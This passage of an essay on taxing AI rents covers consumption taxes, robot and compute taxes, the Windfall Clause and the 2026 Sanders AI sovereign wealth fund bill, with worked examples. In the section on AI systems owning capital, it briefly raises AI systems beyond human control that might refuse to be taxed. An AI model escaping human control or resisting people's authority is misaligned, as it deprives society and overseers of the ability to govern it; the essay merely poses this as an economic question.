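Other economists dispute the size of the increase, and a high markup can exist without any rent. If a program costs $1 million to write and a thousand customers pay $1,000 each, the markup over the cost of a copy is enormous, but the company only breaks even. As software replaces labor and materials, markups would therefore rise even if competition stayed as strong as ever. *Monopoly Myths* (2021), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, argues that superstar firms outperformed their competitors and grew because they invested more in technology and global operations. Such firms could still earn rent, since a better company can earn more than it needed to justify its investment. Barkai's estimate is more relevant to the tax because he subtracts a required return on capital. But profits measured this way can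 still include the return on investments that official statistics miss, such as those in a company's internal organization.

In *Professor Stiglitz on the Challenges of 2027* (Hida, 2026), an interview published in Japanese in December 2026, Stiglitz says that large technology companies use their market power to create great inequality and then use the money to buy political influence, which entrenches their position. He wants above all to regulate that power, and he expects self-regulation by AI companies to fail as it did in banking.

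In the same interview, Stiglitz says the AI boom is very likely to end in a crash. The two views are compatible because a few companies can become dominant while investors as a whole lose money. If the winner in the ten-company example earned $600 instead of $1,100, it would still have a monopoly and a sixfold return. But the industry would lose $400, and a government with a 50% cash-flow tax would pay out $500 and collect $300.

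## Rent taxes, consumption taxes, windfall clauses and public shareholding

Governments can rarely tell exactly which income is rent, because the profits of AI companies mix rent with the reward for risk. If they could, they would need only one new tax, and Korinek and Lockwood conclude that it could take rent at rates approaching 100% without changing what anyone produces. The alternatives to such a tax don't require governments to identify rent, but each either misses some of it or also falls on wages, savings or new investment.

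### Taxing rent when people spend it

A consumption tax applies to all spending, so it taxes rent when the recipient spends it. If a landowner spends $100 of rent and purchases are taxed at 25%, she gets goods priced at $80 and pays $20 in tax. A 20% tax on the rent itself would also leave her with $80 of goods. In general, Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to a tax of t/(1 + t) on income from fixed factors, plus a one-time tax at the same rate on the wealth people hold when the consumption tax begins. Where people still work, their wages are effectively taxed at that rate too.

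The tax does not reduce the normal return. If the landowner saves her $100 at 10% and spends the $110 a year later, she gets goods priced at $88, which is 10% more than she could have bought immediately, so she has the same reason to save as before.

Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if the labor share collapses, because revenue from wage taxes would shrink with it. Suppose people work 0.5% more when the share of pay they keep rises by 1%. By Korinek and Lockwood's formula, labor taxes can then raise at most 50% of output when labor earns two thirds of it, but only 9.5% when labor earns a tenth.

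A consumption tax applies the same rate to wages and old savings as to rent. To take 80% of the landowner's rent, the government would need a rate of 400%, which would also take 80% of what a nurse's wages or a retired couple's savings could buy. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of about 37.5% would replace all current American taxes, but even that would capture only 27% of rent. Higher rates encourage evasion and push people toward things the state cannot tax, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Some rent would also go untaxed because its owners spend it abroad or never spend it.

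If these limits keep consumption taxes too low, Korinek and Lockwood accept some tax on all capital income, including the normal return. The harm from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a low rate does little damage. The argument is stronger when officials cannot separate rent from the normal return, because part of the revenue then comes from rent, and taxing rent does no economic harm. The best rate rises with rent's share of capital income and with how unequally people own the assets that earn it.

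### Taxes on computing power, tokens and robots

Some proposals would tax the most visible parts of AI, such as chips, robots and tokens (the small units of text that models process and companies bill for). A tax on owning chips or robots falls on assets that people can build more of, so it discourages investment even where there is no rent. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore mostly defer such taxes to a much later stage, when AI systems own most capital. If a chip designer earns monopoly profits, they would tax those profits rather than the chips.

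They are more favorable to taxing AI services that consumers buy, such as a household's chatbot subscription or robot cleaner, because this is a consumption tax. They would exempt a law firm's use of the same chatbot, because taxing business use would push companies toward more expensive ways of producing the same thing.

Korinek and Lockwood summarize a different reason to tax robots, from Korinek and Stiglitz's later work on steering technology. Inventors ignore how their choices affect wages across the economy, and a tax on machines that replace workers can make it more profitable to develop tools that help workers instead. Suppose a company can save $10 with a robot or $9 with a tool that makes its workers more productive, and the robot would also lower wages elsewhere by $5. A $2 tax on the robot would cut its savings to $8, so the company would choose the tool. The economy would give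 up $1 of savings, and workers elsewhere would keep $5 in wages.

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how much it costs to compensate workers. If the government wastes 50 cents for every dollar it transfers, making up workers' $5 loss would waste $2.50, so it is better to give up $1 by steering. If the government could compensate them entirely from rent at almost no cost, it should allow the robot. Steering is therefore most useful when rent taxes fall short. Steering toward tools that help workers achieves little once labor has lost most of its value. Korinek and Lockwood then see more use in steering technology toward making consumer goods cheaper.

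### AI systems that own capital

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a distant future in which AI systems own capital and use their earnings for purposes that no consumption tax covers. The government then has to tax the capital itself, including its normal return. They compare this to harvesting from a growing tree, because whatever people take this year cannot grow next year. In their simple model, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, however productive the AI is. This result depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption. In an example where they are less willing and AI capital grows quickly, the best rate is about 11%.

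In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asks why AI systems beyond human control would let people tax them. Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes that these systems pay, so it offers no guidance on how to make them pay.

Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood about taxing capital if people remain in charge. Most countries already tax dividends, interest and corporate profits, although standard theory advises against taxing the normal return. He thinks they do so partly because these taxes make the economic system legitimate in the public's eyes. He also thinks this benefit may far exceed the harm from lower investment. On this view, a tax can be worth having even if much of it falls on something other than rent.

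Weinzierl also disagrees with Korinek and Lockwood about how to spend the money. In their model, everyone receives the same amount. He doubts that a universal basic income would be enough to help societies through mass displacement, and suggests large wage subsidies instead, including for meaningful work that pays little today. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, who find that payments should depend on working only if work has benefits people overlook when deciding whether to take a job. These might include social ties, a daily routine and political stability. The choice between the two policies therefore depends largely on how much people would lose, apart from their pay, by not working.

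### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose a binding contract that AI companies would sign voluntarily. Payments would depend on a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of world output. In their illustrative version, a company pays nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profit above 10%.

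If world output is $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion pays nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion (1%) on the next $900 billion and $200 billion (20%) on the last $1 trillion. The total of $209 billion is about a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had reached the 20% bracket. Apple's 2018 profit was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing.

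The formula is based on the size of a company's profit, regardless of how much of it is rent. If the company's shareholders had put in $20 trillion and required a 10% return, all of the $2 trillion profit would be normal return, but the company would still owe $209 billion, leaving a return of about 9%. Investors who expected this would have put in less. A company that made $50 billion of pure rent would owe nothing. Like a profit tax without refunds, the clause also gives nothing back to companies that try and fail.

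O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such profits are so unlikely and distant that they hardly affect decisions today. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, but at a discount rate of 10% the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million. They add that some loss of innovation may be acceptable, because the public bears many of the harms of innovation and has paid for much of the underlying research.

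This reply weakens as a windfall becomes more likely. By the same method, a company with a 20% chance of owing that amount from ten years ahead would face an expected cost of about $340 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that companies will be less willing to sign once they have a clear prospect of a windfall, so they regard the project as urgent.

O'Keefe and colleagues also take seriously the worry that investors would move to companies that had not signed the clause. As a possible remedy, a signatory could pay in shares and give new investors a prior claim on its profits. This would protect the new investors' money better than a cash payment would. They concede, though, that the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

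No AI company appears to have adopted a Windfall Clause. The closest precedent O'Keefe and colleagues cite is OpenAI's former cap on returns, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI dropped this cap in its 2025 reorganization.

### Buying shares and taking them

Public shareholding has very different effects depending on whether the state pays for the shares. Project B from the earlier example costs $100 and pays $150 a year later. Investors require a 10% return, so $40 of the payout is rent. Once investors know this, they value the project at $136, which would grow to $150 in a year at 10%. The table shows what happens if the state acquires half of the project, with gains measured in year-end value after subtracting the normal return.

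| | State pays now | State receives later | State's gain | Investor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys half the shares at market price | $68 | $75 | $0 | $40 |
| Levies a 50% cash-flow tax | $50 | $75 | $20 | $20 |
| Takes half the shares for nothing | $0 | $75 | $75 | −$35 |

The market price of shares already includes the expected rent, so a state that buys them earns only a normal return and the original owner keeps the rent. Buying shares can still be useful as insurance. If B unexpectedly pays $300, the state receives $150 for its $68. Korinek and Lockwood favor public stakes because the shares should do well when AI erodes wages and the tax revenue from them. But the state has to find the money before share prices rise, and it loses some of it if AI disappoints.

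Taking shares for nothing transfers the rent, but it also takes half of what the investor spent on the project. An investor who saw the levy coming would expect to lose $35 and would not build. A surprise levy would not deter the project, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical, partly because investors would see it as expropriation.

A levy in shares has an administrative advantage, because the government can take half of a company's shares without calculating its profit or rent, or even valuing the company. The company can also pay without having any cash.

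### The proposals of 2026

The main proposal for public shareholding comes from the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who argue in *Let the Public Share in the Rewards of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that systemically important AI companies should pay a new tax in stock instead of cash. In the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, supporters cite a precedent from 1929, when the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds.

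Senator Bernie Sanders took up their framework in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on June 18, 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI services, AI data centers, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Each would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. Conglomerates would first have to separate their AI businesses. A public fund would hold the shares and could pay out 5% of its value each year. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that this would allow a payment of more than $1,000 a year to everyone in America.

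Sanders's office calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to shares that companies issue later. Suppose a company sells $100 of new shares to build a data center. It must give the Treasury an equal number of shares, so private shareholders get only half of the value the data center adds. They recover the $100 only if the data center adds at least $200. The company could avoid this by borrowing or reinvesting its profits, because the Treasury, as half owner, would then bear half of the cost. The levy would therefore burden young companies most, because they depend on selling shares and paying employees with them.

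The bill justifies the tax by describing AI as a public resource built from humanity's books, art, code and conversations. This resembles Henry George's claim that nobody made the land. But a company earns rent from that shared knowledge only if something keeps rivals from using it too, and the bill does not test for this. A robot maker with large sales and thin margins would owe half its shares, just as a monopolist would.

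The fund would also give the government control, through a seven-member commission that would vote the shares and appoint directors. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that a federal presence in boardrooms would create perverse incentives. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, says the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. He adds that the funds of Norway and Alaska hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by holding shares without votes, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for a windfall paid in stock, but it would give up the influence Sanders wants.

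OpenAI and President Trump prefer a voluntary arrangement. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their equity to a public fund. If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, the fund would be a tenth as large, and the same payout rate would give each American about $100 a year. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, call the voluntary approach a mistake and want a compulsory tax. A gift of 5% would certainly deter less investment than a levy of 50%, but companies decide how much to give, and they may expect favorable treatment in return.

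None of these proposals appears to have become law. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and the bill lapses in January 2027 unless both houses approve it first. Cameron's *Silicon Valley Socialism* (October 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion.

### Rents in one country, losses in another

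Sanders's fund would pay Americans, but many of the people who lose from AI may live elsewhere. Suppose an American company earns $100 of rent from a system that replaces call-center workers in the Philippines, who lose $60. The gain is large enough to compensate them, but the American government, which can tax the rent, has little political reason to send the money abroad, and the Philippine government has no claim on the company's profits.

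In a 2021 paper on AI, globalization and economic development, Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI could reverse the gains that poorer countries have made through trade. It may reduce the need for the labor and natural resources that many of these countries sell, while winner-takes-all markets concentrate profits in rich countries. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that if people in rich countries are the first to lose their jobs to automation, they may buy less from poor countries.

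A country without AI companies could still tax the AI services its residents buy. If serving another customer costs almost nothing, a tax on sales revenue can capture some of the foreign seller's monopoly rent without raising prices. Under a 20% tax, the seller keeps 80% of its revenue, and the price that maximized its revenue before the tax still maximizes its share. But running advanced AI costs money, so customers would bear part of the tax. Tax receipts would depend on how much AI the country bought, not on how much income its workers had lost, so a country whose call centers closed because foreign clients switched to AI might collect very little.

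O'Keefe and colleagues see this problem as a main reason to prefer a Windfall Clause to national taxes, since a contract can direct money across borders. They leave open whether the money should go to countries equally, to people equally or first to the poorest. But their illustrative formula raises substantial sums only after a single company's profit passes 1% of world output, and workers in poorer countries could lose their jobs long before then.
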